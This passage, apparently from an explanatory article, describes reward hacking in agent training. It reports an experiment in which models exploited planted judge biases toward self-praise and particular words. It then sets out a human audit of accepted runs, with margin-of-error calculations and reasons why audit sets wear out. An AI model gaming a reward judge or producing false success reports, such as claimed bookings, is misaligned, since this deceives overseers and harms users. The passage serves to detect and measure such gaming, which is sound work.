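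Standard benchmarks revealed the exploitation only in some cases. On health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, but training with the bonus for particular words raised it to 44.4. A developer would have noticed the damage from self-praise, but could have mistaken the other result for ordinary progress. Among the instruction-following models, the self-praising model scored higher on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, than the model trained without the bias (10.5 versus 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model judging Arena-Hard also gave higher scores for the exploited features.

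Even the clean score isn't fully independent, because both judges are Qwen3.5-27B and share any bias the model already had. The experiment isolates the planted error, but a developer who doesn't know the error in advance can't compute a clean score and needs another way to measure success.

### Auditing the accepted runs

Human review of accepted runs provides such a measurement. A developer could proceed as follows:

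1. Before training, reserve a set of tasks and choose the lowest acceptable precision, for example 75%.
2. At each checkpoint (a saved version of the agent), run the agent on the reserved tasks and apply the training judge.
3. Draw a random sample of the accepted runs and have people check the actual outcome, such as the hotel's reservation. The reviewers shouldn't know which checkpoint produced a run or how the judge explained its verdict.
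4. Pause training if the estimated precision falls below the floor.

Task checkers, where they exist, can replace some of the human work. A probing verifier like VAGEN can too, as long as it doesn't also supply the reward and people check a sample of its verdicts. A similar audit of accepted runs on the training tasks would show directly how many false successes the reward is reinforcing.

If a share $q$ of the accepted runs are false successes and reviewers check $n$ of them, the estimate has a 95% margin of about

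$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

With 20% false successes, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 100 reviews and about 4 for 400. The table applies these margins to a floor of 75%.

| Reviews per checkpoint | Chance of pausing if precision is really 80%, one audit | Same, at least once in ten audits | Chance of pausing if precision is really 70%, one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 60% | 84% |
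| 400 | 0.6% | 6% | 98% |

A developer who reviews 100 runs at each of ten checkpoints will probably stop at least once because of a false alarm. Reviewing 400 runs per checkpoint would avoid most false alarms, but would take about 33 hours each time at five minutes per run. It takes less time to review 100 runs routinely and add more when the first estimate is near or below the floor.

These calculations assume that the reviewed runs are independent, but attempts at the same task often fail in the same way. If the outcomes of runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs, five from each of 20 tasks, give about as much information as 33 independent runs, and the margin of error grows from 8 points to 14. Reviewing one run from each of 100 tasks is better.

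Precision also needs to be read alongside the acceptance rate. In this invented example, the judge accepts more runs at each checkpoint, but a smaller share of them are real successes.

| Checkpoint | Runs accepted | Precision | Accepted true successes, share of all runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 12% |
| 2 | 85% | 65% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

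A floor of 75% would pause training by the second checkpoint, which has the most true successes. Pausing is right if a false report of a booking does serious harm, because false successes have more than doubled by then. If users always check their bookings, the second checkpoint may be preferable. Checking a small sample of rejected runs would also give an estimate of how many true successes the judge missed.

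### Why an audit set wears out

An audit gives a fair estimate for a checkpoint that the developer chose in advance. If the developer audits many checkpoints and keeps the one with the best result, that result is probably too high. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true precision of 80%, and reviewers check 100 runs from each. The best result will be about 87% by chance alone, or about 84% if reviewers check 400 runs from each. A fresh audit of that checkpoint would give 80% on average.

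Using the same tasks for every checkpoint removes some of this random variation, because each checkpoint faces the same easy and hard cases. But each time the developer uses the results to choose a checkpoint, reword the judge's prompt or change a penalty, the choice favours whatever happens to work on those tasks. After many such decisions, the agent and judge may perform better on the audit set than on new tasks, even though neither was trained on it.

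Adding the audit labels to the reward model's training data speeds this up. The reward model then learns the correct verdicts on the audited runs, so its accuracy on them no longer indicates how well it judges unfamiliar runs.

A developer can keep audits reliable for longer by drawing new tasks for each one, or by telling the team only whether a checkpoint passed, not its exact score. The final estimate should come from tasks that influenced no earlier decision. For example, a developer with 1,000 reviews could use 100 on each of six checkpoints and keep 400 for a single audit of the version chosen for release.
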